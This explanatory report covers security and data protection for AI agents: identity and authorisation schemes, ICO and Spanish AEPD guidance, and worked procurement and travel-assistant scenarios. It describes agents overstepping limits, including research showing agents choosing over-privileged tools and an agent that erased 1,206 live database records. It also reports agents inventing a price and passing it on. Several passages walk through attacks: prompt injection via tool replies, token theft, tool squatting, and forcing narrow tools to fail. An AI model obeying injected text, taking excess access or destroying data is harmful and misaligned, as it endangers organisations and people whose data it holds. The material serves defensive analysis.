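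In identity spoofing, an attacker poses as an agent or a user, often with a stolen key. The attacker can then send requests to a finance system without going through the model.

Prompt injection can trigger some of these failures, but none of them requires it. The employee who wanted the firewall logs deleted asked openly through the normal channel, so a model that ignored every instruction hidden in emails and web pages might still have deleted the logs. Good permissions don't make injection harmless either. A travel assistant may properly have access to a passport number to book flights, but a hidden instruction can still make it misuse the number.

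### The procurement agent

In the agencies' most detailed example, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions trigger no alerts, and the logs look normal because every action appears under the name of a trusted agent.

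The guidance doesn't give the rights of each party, so suppose that Maria is the user and that the tool looks up delivery dates.

| | Maria | Procurement agent | Delivery-date tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Read her department's | Read and change all | None |
| Payments | Request up to £500, approve none | Approve any amount | None |
| Email | Her own suppliers | All vendors | None |

The attacker starts with only the tool's rights, which are useless to them, but can gain use of the agent's rights in two ways. They can inject instructions into the tool's reply for the agent to follow. If the harness gave the tool the agent's token so that the tool could look up order numbers, the attacker can also copy the token and call the finance system directly.

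Suppose the finance system checks the agent's rights only when the agent starts up, and stores the result. The attacker can use those rights to change a supplier's bank details and approve an £80,000 payment to the new account. If the organisation withdraws the rights on Monday but the agent doesn't restart until Friday, the finance system will keep applying the old result until Friday. The agencies call this a stale "allow" decision. In their scenario about a customer support agent, an attacker who has compromised a scheduling component also uses stored permissions to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

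If the system checks every call against the agent's current rights, revoking a right takes effect at the next call. But the checks only enforce the limits that have been set. If the agent may approve any amount, an attacker who misuses its authority can get an £80,000 payment through. With a limit of £5,000 per payment, the attacker would need 16 payments to steal the same sum and would be more likely to be noticed.

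If the system checks every call against Maria's rights, it refuses the payment, because Maria can't approve payments. This addresses the confused deputy problem, since the agent no longer adds its own rights to those of the person it serves. The attacker can still read her department's contracts, write to her suppliers and request £500, which is enough for a small fraud.

Checking the requesting user's rights has weaknesses too. An attacker may benefit from waiting until the finance director uses the same agent, because the attacker then gets the director's rights. The finance system also needs a reliable way to identify who made the request. If the model fills in the name, injected text can get it to fill in the director's, so the harness or the login system has to attach the name where the model can't alter it. And an agent that runs every night on a schedule has no requesting user, so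 there are no user rights to check.

A stricter rule allows only what the user, the agent and the task all permit:

allowed actions = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". If the director may approve up to £1 million, the agent may approve up to £5,000 and the task is to pay one £300 invoice, the attacker can at most interfere with that invoice.

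The agencies recommend giving agents minimal privileges and checking each request through a central service. They do not specify whose rights the service should check. An organisation could follow the advice on checking by looking only at the agent's rights, but its protection would then depend entirely on having kept those rights small.

### Chains of agents and other people's tools

Suppose a second agent pays every invoice that the procurement agent has marked as approved. If an attacker controls the procurement agent, the second agent will pay a fraudulent invoice even if it has narrow permissions and works as its developer intended. Checking the second agent's permissions would not reveal the problem. Its developer would have to make it verify the approval with the finance system or the person who gave it.

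Permissions that are harmless on their own can also become dangerous when agents combine them. One agent might have access to salaries but no way to send email outside the company, while another can send email but not open the salary files. If the two can exchange messages, they can work together to leak the salaries. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across an organisation before any agent runs. The analysis can show where the organisation should redesign permissions or require approval. It complements checks on individual tool calls, since a check on one agent's email may not reveal where the text came from.

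Using tools from outside the organisation means running code written by strangers. The agencies describe "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a legitimate name or a similar one. A developer who wants "invoice-reader" might install "invoice_reader". Agents can make the same mistake. They also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can make a malicious tool more likely to be chosen by describing it persuasively. Some tools also load new packages while they run, so the code that runs may differ from the code someone reviewed.

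The agencies therefore tell developers and vendors to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, verify the list regularly and write tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. An auditor could compare the list with the tools recorded in the agent's logs. An outdated list may leave an agent with access that nobody meant it to keep.

Mistakes can spread from one agent to the next even without an attacker. When a price lookup fails, an agent may make up a plausible price and pass it on, and the next agent can't tell it from a real one. In the agencies' scenario of spreading mistakes, agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand each other vague sub-tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs that others accept, and one eventually picks a malicious tool. The scenario combines so many failures that its likelihood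 is hard to judge, but the false price alone could cause a bad purchase.

To contain such errors, the agencies suggest separating the agents that read from those that act, and requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action. For high-stakes actions, they suggest that a person also approve. Agreement between agents offers less protection if they run on similar models. The Gray Swan competition showed that one injection can work on many models, so a second agent that reads the same poisoned text may well make the same mistake.

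### How the technical remedies work

An organisation gives an agent its own cryptographic identity by creating a pair of linked keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret, and a registry lists the public key with the agent's name and role. When the agent contacts the finance system, for example, it signs a fresh piece of data with the private key, and the finance system checks the signature with the public key. The agencies say that systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and that organisations should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. SPIFFE, an existing framework, issues such identities to programs.

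This stops an impostor who knows only the agent's name, and it separates the agent's actions from Maria's in the log. It doesn't help against a hijacked agent, which still has its key and will sign the attacker's requests. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. An agent hijacked by prompt injection would pass that test too, because the attacker has changed only the text the agent reads.

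Stolen credentials are less useful to a thief if they expire quickly. Many agents carry API keys, which give anyone who holds them access to a service and may stay valid for months. According to NIST's August post, these keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to a thief who finds it in last week's log. Another method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a private key, so a thief needs both. This would stop the attacker who copied the procurement agent's token from the delivery-date tool, as long as the tool never had the private key, but it would not stop the attacker who injected instructions.

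NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may find an abandoned credential elsewhere in the organisation and use it to gain more rights.

In per-request authorisation, a central program checks the details of each proposed action and allows or denies it, and another program enforces the decision. The decision can only be as precise as the permissions. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use another without handing over a password, traditionally issues tokens with broad permissions such as "payments". The Rich Authorization Requests extension can narrow a permission to, for example, a £42 payment to one supplier.

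*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks least privilege down into five levels, which the procurement agent can illustrate:

- **Tool inventory:** the agent can't see the payroll tool at all.
- **Invocation:** it can't call the payment tool while it is only comparing prices.
- **Argument:** it can pay only approved suppliers, up to a set amount.
- **Data:** the contract tool removes bank details before it returns the text to the model.
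- **Delegation:** a sub-agent that checks prices can't make payments.

Checks at the argument level matter most for the £80,000 theft, because a check on the tool's name alone would not distinguish a payment to a thief from a payment to the paper supplier.

Delegation needs its own record because authority can pass through several agents, and the record helps investigators trace who authorised an action. When Maria asks the procurement agent to find cheaper paper, the login system can issue it a token that names them both. If the agent hands the price search to a sub-agent, the login system issues a second token, which adds the sub-agent's name, only allows it to read catalogues and expires after an hour. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to carry this information along the chain and reduce the authority at each step. The agencies say that agents must not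 change their own privileges, and that delegation without approval must have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Expiry also prevents privilege creep, because access ends without anyone having to remove it.

### The US work on agent identity

The NCCoE published its concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The project is separate from NIST's January request for information about agent security. Booth and colleagues propose to test how well existing identity standards work for agents inside organisations, possibly in office work, security analysis and software development. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and relies on OAuth. The project is meant to produce a practice guide, with example systems built in the NCCoE's laboratories.

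The project leaves out agents from untrusted sources outside the organisation, which makes the first stage manageable but postpones a hard problem. A hotel, for example, can't enter every customer's travel assistant in its registry, and if a customer has shared a password with the assistant, the hotel may not know that it is dealing with an agent. According to NIST's post, the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for logins, is in the early stages of work on credentials that tie an agent to its user. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops another login standard, told NIST in March that the use of identity systems is still maturing and that organisations have not yet put in place the finer control expected for both people and agents.

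Since then the NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. The August post drew on those comments, and NIST followed it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth, Fisher and two others. The practice guide has yet to appear. In mid-November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments" and described the project as a potential one. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper had "AI".)

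A practice guide could give operators a working configuration to copy and auditors a reference to check operators' configurations against. For now, the August post is more useful than the concept paper, which consists mostly of questions. The post advises organisations to give each agent its own identifier and credentials and to use short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. It also names standards that already support this.

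### Evidence that agents have and use too much access

Agents are entering an environment where ordinary accounts and scripts already tend to have more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

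*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose tools with more privileges than they need. The researchers wrote 544 simulated scenarios, each with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six could complete the task. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the user's whole workspace, including email and files. The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, with faults such as connection errors, and gave each agent up to five turns. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool while it still had a lower-privilege one to try.

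Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after one weaker tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Most models also chose tools that gave administrator rights or skipped a safety check more often than tools that affected more people or systems than necessary.

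The scoring is a little harsh, because a person might also try a tool with broader permissions after two failures. But a connection error is no evidence that the task needs more authority. If agents behave this way in real systems, an attacker may be able to push an agent towards a tool with broad permissions by making a narrower one fail, without injecting any text.

Written instructions to the model gave limited protection once tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement by training models to prefer the weaker tools, and the models largely kept their general abilities. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses a similar method, which defines the authority sufficient for each task and penalises only the excess. A simpler idea is to label each tool with its privilege level. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege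 of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) compares this with telling the model to prefer tools with less privilege. The Model Context Protocol already lets tool providers attach hints about what a tool does, but the paper reports finding no evaluation of whether agents use them.

There is less evidence from real incidents. Okta, which sells identity software, describes an agent at the coding company Replit that erased 1,206 executive records from a live database within seconds in July 2025, with no attacker involved. The agent could not have erased those records if it had been able only to read the live database and had been given a copy to experiment on. The agencies' procurement scenario is hypothetical, and they cite no actual breach that followed the same course. There is good evidence that agents use more authority than they need, but much less on how often attackers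 exploit it.

### Whether narrow permissions make agents useless

Companies buy agents to handle work that nobody has planned in detail, and strict permissions can get in the way. If the usual supplier stops selling Maria's paper, a good agent would look for another supplier, but an agent with access to only one supplier's catalogue would have to stop and ask. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* acknowledges that this flexibility makes agents valuable and tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. Constant requests for permission are a poor alternative because people start to approve them without reading them.

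The finding that accounts used 1% of their permissions suggests that organisations could remove many permissions without anyone noticing. But it is easier to identify unneeded permissions afterwards than in advance, and a permission used once a year may be essential on that day. Yang and colleagues' scenarios can't resolve this problem, because the researchers designed them so that the weaker tools were always sufficient.

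Changing the permissions with the task is more promising. The procurement agent may need many tools over a month, but only a few at any moment. AgenTRIM checks what each tool actually does before deployment, then filters the available tools at every step. Another system, PAuth, works out the permissions from the user's request. "Find a cheaper paper supplier" could give the agent access to several catalogues but not to the payment system. However, requests can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. The permissions should therefore come only from the user's own words, just as the plan does in designs that separate trusted from untrusted data.

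It is still unclear how much these controls reduce agents' usefulness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such controls, and argues that they should measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped. The six agencies are more cautious, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most of what their procurement agent does.

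That seems stricter than necessary for routine purchases. An agent that can read several catalogues and spend up to £500 at approved suppliers can still reorder paper and find a new supplier for Maria to approve. A coding agent that has to trace a fault through an unfamiliar system is harder to restrict, because the search may lead anywhere. But most of the search requires only read access, and the operator can withhold permission to change the live system until the agent has found the fault and proposed a repair.

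## Personal data in an agent's memory, tools and decisions

An agent can stay within its permissions, resist every attack and still break data protection law. The law limits why an organisation can use personal data, how much it can use and how long it can keep the data. These limits still apply when an agent has permission to open a mailbox.

The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK GDPR follows it closely. Both cover personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Neither covers purely personal or household activities, so suppose an employer runs the travel assistant and an employee, Daniel, asks it to arrange his trip to the Lisbon conference. The Spanish data protection regulator (AEPD) uses a similar case in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), where an agent finds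 a trip in an employee's diary, checks transport and exchange rates, and buys the tickets.

### One trip, from the mailbox to the booking

The assistant starts by searching Daniel's work mailbox for "Lisbon". The search returns the organisers' message with the dates and an email from his friend Sofia, who is joining him for the weekend. In her email, Sofia mentions that she is having chemotherapy and can't manage stairs. The harness adds both messages to the model's input.

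The task needed only two dates, so this strains data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use only the personal data its purpose requires. AEPD gives the example of an event's guest list. To check whether an employee is on it, an agent could download the whole list, including everyone else's details, or ask the organiser about that one person. A mailbox tool could likewise return only dates and booking references. AEPD argues that minimisation depends on how the organisation designs the work, whether a person or an agent carries it out. This is true but incomplete, because a human assistant who came across Sofia's email would probably skip it and not copy it into a log.

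The model may then draw conclusions from what it has read. It might look for a hotel with a lift near a hospital, or it might misread the email and record that Daniel has cancer. That false record breaches the accuracy principle, which requires organisations to keep personal data correct and fix errors promptly. The ICO warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which such an error spreads to databases and other agents.

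Both conclusions concern someone's health, which is a special category of data, as are religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, among others. The law forbids organisations to use such data unless a listed condition applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Sofia has not consented, and it is hard to see which other condition would let Daniel's employer use her diagnosis to book a hotel. The ICO advises organisations to assess whether an agent could infer special category data, even when its purpose is unrelated to health. If it could, they need a valid condition or a technical measure that prevents it. A filter could pass on "needs step-free access" and drop the diagnosis. The phrase still hints at a health problem, but it reveals far less and is all the hotel search requires.

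When the booking is complete, the harness saves a note for next time. Under the principle of storage limitation, an organisation should keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. An agent that saves whatever seems interesting will keep Daniel's preference for aisle seats, which will be useful on his next trip, but also the information about Sofia's illness, which has no use after the weekend and arguably had none before it.

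Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for a stated purpose and not to use it later for an incompatible one. A year after the conference, the same agent might help the personnel department choose staff for a posting abroad and find the mistaken note about Daniel's cancer. The ICO expects organisations using open-ended agents to be tempted to state their purposes so broadly that they cover almost anything. It advises them to set a specific purpose for each stage of processing instead.

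The assistant has meanwhile sent the emails to a language model provider, a query for hotels with lifts near a hospital to a search service, and Daniel's name and card number to the hotel. The transparency principle requires an organisation to tell people who is using their data, why, and who receives it. AEPD points out that each call to an outside service is in effect a partial output of the agent, which the user and the organisation may never see. The employer can tell Daniel about these recipients in a staff privacy notice. It also owes Sofia an explanation, because the law covers people whose data an organisation gets from someone else. But the employer probably doesn't know that the agent has read about her. The ICO calls this "invisible processing", and people who don't know about it can't exercise their rights.

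### Leaks by attack, by design and by accumulation

An attacker can take personal data by hiding instructions in a web page, as in the passport theft described earlier. Data can also leak without an attacker when the agent sends out what its configuration allows. For example, it may attach a document whose hidden metadata gives the author's name, location and editing history. AEPD also worries about "deep research" agents, which can search hundreds of websites and compile scattered facts about a private individual into a detailed report that nobody had a legal basis to make.

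The ICO attributes some of this leakage to business models. A general-purpose personal assistant is more useful, and easier to sell, if it can combine someone's messages, calendar, accounts and identity documents. The supplier then holds in one place data that used to be spread across many services, which makes a breach worse and surveillance easier, even if the assistant is better protected against hidden instructions.

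AEPD's guidance describes a silent, gradual loss of sensitive information through questions and answers that each look legitimate. The Spanish original calls this "shadow-leak", and the English version calls it "model leakage". Suppose a colleague is allowed to ask the travel assistant about Daniel's availability. One week he asks whether Daniel is free on Thursday mornings and learns that he isn't. Later he asks which taxi destinations Daniel books most often, and then whether Daniel has postponed any long flights. No single answer mentions an illness, but together they suggest a course of hospital treatment.

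AEPD is not entirely consistent about whether shadow leaks are attacks. It lists them among the threats from authorised processing and in one place describes them as a side effect of normal operation, but its examples include repeated questions designed to extract an agent's memory. Daniel loses control of the same information whether the colleague is prying or only trying to arrange a meeting.

A filter that inspects one answer at a time will miss this kind of leak. AEPD recommends looking for improper connections between queries and monitoring query patterns over long periods. To do that, an employer has to keep records of who asked what, which creates the sort of employee profile that AEPD warns about elsewhere in the same document. Restricting what the assistant can look up for colleagues seems a better first step. For example, it could answer only questions about free slots in the calendar.

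The ICO and AEPD describe these risks without estimating how common they are. The security experiments in earlier sections provide some of the missing evidence. The Gray Swan competition is relevant to data leaks caused by attacks. Yang and colleagues' finding that agents often pick more powerful tools than they need is relevant to data minimisation. For example, an agent that opens a whole workspace to answer a calendar question exposes other people's messages to the model even if its answer is correct.

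Yang and colleagues counted tool choices, so their results do not show how much information would have reached an outsider. To measure disclosure, a tester could put facts that the task does not need, such as Sofia's illness, in the mailbox and count how often they appear in the forms and messages that the agent sends. The test would need no attacker. It should also record whether the agent completed the booking, because an agent could avoid leaking anything by sending nothing.

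### When Sofia asks for deletion

Suppose Sofia learns that the assistant has read her email, and she asks Daniel's employer to erase the data it holds about her. The GDPR gives her a right to erasure in several situations, including when the employer no longer needs the data or had no legal basis for using it. The right has exceptions, such as when a law requires the employer to keep the data.

The employer can find the original email easily, but the agent has made other copies. The long-term memory may contain a note about Daniel's travel companion, and perhaps a summary of the trip that the agent uses as an example when planning others. The harness's log contains the text it sent to the model, and the model provider and search service may have their own logs. The law firm Osborne Clarke concludes from the AEPD's guidance that an organisation must be able to locate prompts and intermediate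 material as well as final outputs. In practice, meeting such requests therefore requires detailed tracing.

A search for "Sofia" will miss a note that says only "companion needs a lift". If the harness had labelled each memory entry with its source, the employer could find the note and delete it along with everything else that came from her email. AEPD recommends such labels, along with tools for searching and erasing an agent's memory.

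Telling the assistant to forget Sofia is not enough. AEPD distinguishes switching off stored memory from prompting a model to disregard it, which leaves the data in place. Agents mostly "learn" by saving files and database entries, which the employer can delete, rather than by retraining the language model. Deletion is much harder if someone has used the conversation to train the model. The ICO notes that corrections range from a simple reset of preferences to more fundamental changes to a model.

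Logs create the most difficult conflict, because an investigator needs them to find out what the agent did, and Sofia's request may depend on them too, but her diagnosis stays in a complete log long after the booking. AEPD suggests recording only what traceability and security require, replacing names with codes and setting expiry dates. For a model that serves several of an organisation's activities, it recommends logging only the source and type of each request, and keeping the content in a separate log for each activity, under the organisation's own rules. This reduces the number of places to search, but the employer still has to decide how long an investigator may need the text.

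### Controllers, processors and the chain between them

Data protection law assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and has most of the obligations. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, following its instructions and within limits set by a contract. An AI agent can be neither, because it is not a legal person. The ICO says organisations remain responsible even if they blame the software for errors.

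AEPD recommends that the employer first ask what role each company would have had before agents, when an office assistant or an outside travel agency would have made Daniel's booking. Applied to the trip, AEPD's analysis gives the following results.

| What the assistant does | Role of the outside company |
|---|---|
| Checks the weather without revealing who is asking | None |
| Sends text without personal data to a model whose provider keeps a history linked to Daniel | Processor |
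| Sends Daniel's itinerary to an outside model for planning | Processor |
| Fetches Daniel's bill from a car rental firm that his employer has hired | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely on another company's agent service | Processor |

The comparison works well when the employer knows in advance which companies the agent will use. AEPD tells controllers to document the data flows and identify the role of every third party. An agent that chooses its services while it runs might contact a booking site the employer has never heard of, so the employer can't have documented the site's role or read its terms. The employer can avoid this problem by restricting the assistant to an approved list of services. The six security agencies recommend such a list to keep out malicious tools, and it also lets the employer know who receives Daniel's data.

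A model provider's role can also change. It is a processor if it only answers the assistant's requests, but if it also uses Daniel's emails to train its next model, it is pursuing its own purpose and needs its own legal basis. According to the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, processors may make operational decisions, such as which hardware to use, but not overarching decisions about the processing. Decisions about planning software do not fit easily into either category. A developer that builds an agent to search a user's whole mailbox before every task has decided much about how its customers process data, even if it considers the search a product feature.

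Two organisations that jointly decide why and how personal data is processed are joint controllers and must agree who does what. The ABI, a British professional body for investigators, notes that courts have found joint controllership even where one party had no access to the data. An agent's developer may therefore be responsible even if it never sees Daniel's emails. It is uncertain how far the courts would take this, because a joint controller must have had a real influence on those decisions, and employers usually configure the agents they buy.

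An agent can also add companies to the chain by clicking "accept". If the assistant accepts a news site's cookies to read about a rail strike, it may create a relationship between Daniel and a new controller without his knowledge. AEPD says that agents should not consent automatically without some form of control. It suggests identifying users to outside services with one-time tokens, which make it harder for those services to profile Daniel or treat the agent's click as his consent.

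Suppose Daniel finds the official assistant too slow, so he builds his own agent and connects it to his work mailbox. AEPD calls this "BYOAgentic", for "Build Your Own Agentic", by analogy with the older problem of employees bringing their own devices to work. The employer has no contract with the company behind Daniel's agent, has not assessed the risks and doesn't know that the agent's memory now contains customers' details. If a customer asks for a copy of their data, the employer will unknowingly give an incomplete answer.

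Daniel has probably broken the company's rules, and he may become a controller if he uses the data for his own purposes. The employer is still responsible, because AEPD says that users' responsibilities have limits and can't replace the controller's own diligence. The ICO adds that some agents exist only for a single task, so an annual inventory would miss them. A ban without an approved alternative would probably lead employees to hide the practice more. A company could provide a tool that employees can adapt, connect it only to approved data, and block outside software from its mailboxes.

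### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still take such decisions if a contract with the person makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must explain the logic involved and the likely consequences. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to special category data.

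Most of what the travel assistant does falls outside Article 22. Choosing the 9.40 flight instead of the 11.15 is an automated decision, but it has little effect on Daniel's life. AEPD says the same of an agent that finds events and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests. A decision is significant if it could seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The ICO's example of a lettings agent that assesses the reliability of potential tenants could easily qualify, since a wrong fact in the agent's memory could stop someone from getting a home.

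Some decisions fall between these examples and look minor when the agent takes them. Suppose the employer lets the assistant refuse trips that exceed a budget, and it turns down Daniel's conference three years in a row. If attending conferences counts towards promotion, the refusals may together affect him significantly, although no single refusal would. An employer that assesses each tool call separately would miss this combined effect.

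Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person can influence the decision. The AEPD's criteria for judging this include whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the training to understand it, independence from pressure, and enough information and time.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed certain restrictions on automated decision-making, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*. The Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, which count a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. An organisation may now make significant decisions this way on most of the usual legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The stricter approach still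 applies when a decision relies wholly or partly on special category data.

That exception matters more for agents than for older scoring software, whose designers chose its inputs. Suppose a British employer lets its agent choose who gets the posting abroad and relies on the relaxed rules. The agent finds the note about Daniel's supposed cancer and ranks him lower. The decision now rests partly on health data, so the stricter rules apply, but nobody at the company knows. Daniel has been told that he may contest the decision, but he doesn't know that the note affected it. The employer could find out from a record of everything the agent read, or avoid the problem by giving the agent only the fields relevant to the posting.

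### What the ICO's report asks of organisations

The ICO presents its January 2026 report as early thoughts on a technology with many unproven uses. The report explains how agents work and sets out four scenarios for how widely organisations might adopt agents and how capable agents might become over the next two to five years. The risks it identifies include unclear responsibility in supply chains, more automated decisions, overly broad purposes for processing data, excessive processing and the unintended inference of sensitive data. It also covers obstacles to people's rights, new security threats and the concentration of data in personal assistants. It excludes job losses, environmental effects and competition from its scope.

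Its central finding is that design determines much of the privacy risk. Its examples of poor implementation are systems with no clear purpose, systems connected to databases they don't need, and systems that nobody can monitor or stop. Unusually, it also discusses what agents could do for privacy. In one possible future, "DPO agents" would help data protection officers, the staff who monitor an organisation's compliance, by scanning for risky new uses of data and helping to detect breaches.

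Most of the ICO's advice fails the test for concrete controls. It says that organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". This identifies who must act and roughly what they must avoid, but an organisation can nearly always think of a present reason for wanting the data, and the ICO doesn't say how an inspector should judge that reason. It mentions masking personal information, asking a person before the agent opens personal data, and observing what the agent does, but only as examples of good practice, and it doesn't say when to use each.

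The report's firmer parts restate existing law, such as the duties to assess high-risk processing before it starts and to have a valid condition for using special category data. Both duties predate agents built on language models. The report explains how they might apply to these agents, and an organisation that ignored the explanation could still break the underlying law.

Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* suggests that the ICO's document may foreshadow the regulator's direction. The document is a survey and gives companies few instructions. The ICO planned to follow it with workshops for industry, updated guidance on automated decisions and a code of practice on AI, which would be a better place for specific requirements.

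### What the AEPD's guidance asks of organisations

AEPD published its guidance in February 2026 for controllers and processors that want to use agents. The guidance doesn't cover domestic use or the development of language models. It describes the technology first, then vulnerabilities, compliance questions, threats and finally measures. AEPD warns against both "irrational rejection" and "uncritical acceptance" of agents.

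AEPD wants organisations to assign responsibility for agents to named roles, involve the data protection officer in design and start with low-risk uses. It recommends "golden testing", in which an organisation keeps a set of inputs with known correct results and reruns them when something changes. If the assistant used to find the Lisbon dates without opening Sofia's email but opens it after an update, the test would reveal the problem. AEPD also wants controllers to keep reviewing suppliers' terms, because online services often change them unilaterally. It suggests that an agent could review the terms, as an example of how agents could benefit privacy.

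AEPD's guidance applies data minimisation to each operation an agent performs. When an agent replies to an email, the step that checks the grammar does not need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message needs the name but not the content. To apply this to its files, a company first has to know what they contain. AEPD recommends labelling data, including meeting notes and old emails, by source, quality and permitted use, and filtering what passes between steps. Labelling years of email is a great deal of work, and the guidance gives little detail on the effort required.

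AEPD recommends dividing an agent's memory into separate compartments for different purposes, cases and users. It also recommends keeping the organisation's own rules separate from users' preferences, so that one employee's habits don't influence decisions about others. Its other recommendations are to set retention periods, allow memory to be switched off for risky sub-tasks, and regularly remove outdated entries and stray passwords.

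The controller chooses one of four levels of autonomy for each use: the agent proposes and a person acts, the two collaborate, the agent acts after consultation or approval, or the agent acts while a person observes. AEPD suggests approval before irreversible actions, such as payments or permanent deletion, and when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice the median length. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop or starts opening data in bulk.

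The next table applies the test for concrete controls to five of these measures. The controller is responsible for all five, and an auditor could carry out the checks.

| Measure | Does AEPD say when it applies? | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the content of requests out of a shared model's logs | Yes, when the model serves several activities | Inspect the logs and the provider's settings |
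| Divide memory into compartments | Partly, since the controller decides how finely | Plant a fact in one compartment and ask for it from another |
| Delete data after fixed periods | Partly, since AEPD gives no periods | Search for entries past their date |
| Require approval for irreversible actions | Yes, with examples | Compare payments with recorded approvals |
| Train managers, technical staff and users | No level or frequency | None beyond attendance records |

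Several of these are real controls, and the document is much more useful to an engineer than the ICO's. But AEPD presents its measures as a non-exhaustive list that organisations could adopt, and leaves most of the selection to them. It warns against piling up measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "checkbox security" or "security theatre". A company could therefore adopt three measures from the 71-page document and argue that it had followed the advice. The safeguard against this is the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. AEPD says that a decision about an agent's autonomy must be justified, based on evidence and documented, so an inspector can at least demand the reasons.

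AEPD also recommends the "Rule of 2", which is closer to a fixed limit and which it borrows from browser security and later work on agents. Under this rule, an organisation should not allow an agent to have all three of these abilities at once: processing input that nobody controls, accessing sensitive information, and acting automatically. The travel assistant has all three, so it would have to lose one, for example by asking Daniel to approve every booking and message. The rule resembles Willison's trifecta but is broader, because it covers any automatic action rather than only ways to send data out, so it would also apply to an agent that might delete files in response to a stranger's email.

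AEPD calls the rule a minimum that focuses on cybersecurity. An agent that follows it can still violate every principle in this section. For example, if Daniel's assistant can only read and recommend, it lacks the third ability, but it may still read about Sofia's illness, wrongly attribute it to Daniel and remember it for years.

Some scholars doubt that careful design is enough. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (September 2026) that agents fundamentally challenge laws that depend on assumptions about consent, purpose limitation and the line between personal and non-personal data. Consent, for instance, assumes that someone can describe in advance how data will be used, but an agent may devise a use while it runs. AEPD in effect answers that the organisation chose the agent and can restrict it. This seems right for a travel assistant with an approved list of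 services and a divided memory, but it is a much weaker answer for a general-purpose assistant whose selling point is that nobody has to specify its purpose in advance.

### What other authorities have published

Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic AI* compares the ICO and AEPD texts with a November 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and with guidance that the Turkish authority, KVKK, published on 12 March 2026.

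France followed in July with a joint note from its data protection authority and its advisory council on AI and digital technology. The note (CNIL, 2026) examines the shift from software that assists with decisions to software that makes them, and how opaque flows between agents make it unclear who is responsible. It also considers how to make the GDPR's principles effective and adapt recommendations to particular sectors. According to a summary by the newsletter DPA, the note finds that persistent memory and access to outside data may affect purpose limitation, minimisation, transparency and storage limitation. The ICO and AEPD raised much the same concerns. TrustArc's *Best Practices* (2026) classes the note as non-binding.

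UD's *Your Organisation Is Deploying AI Agents That Touch Personal Data* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued an alert on 16 March that named a particular agent, OpenClaw. UD, which sells technology services, takes the alert as a sign that enforcement is coming, though an alert alone doesn't establish that. On 25 August the commissioner published guidance on protecting personal data when using agents. Conventus Law explains that organisations should read it together with the commissioner's 2024 framework, which covers buying and using AI systems in general.

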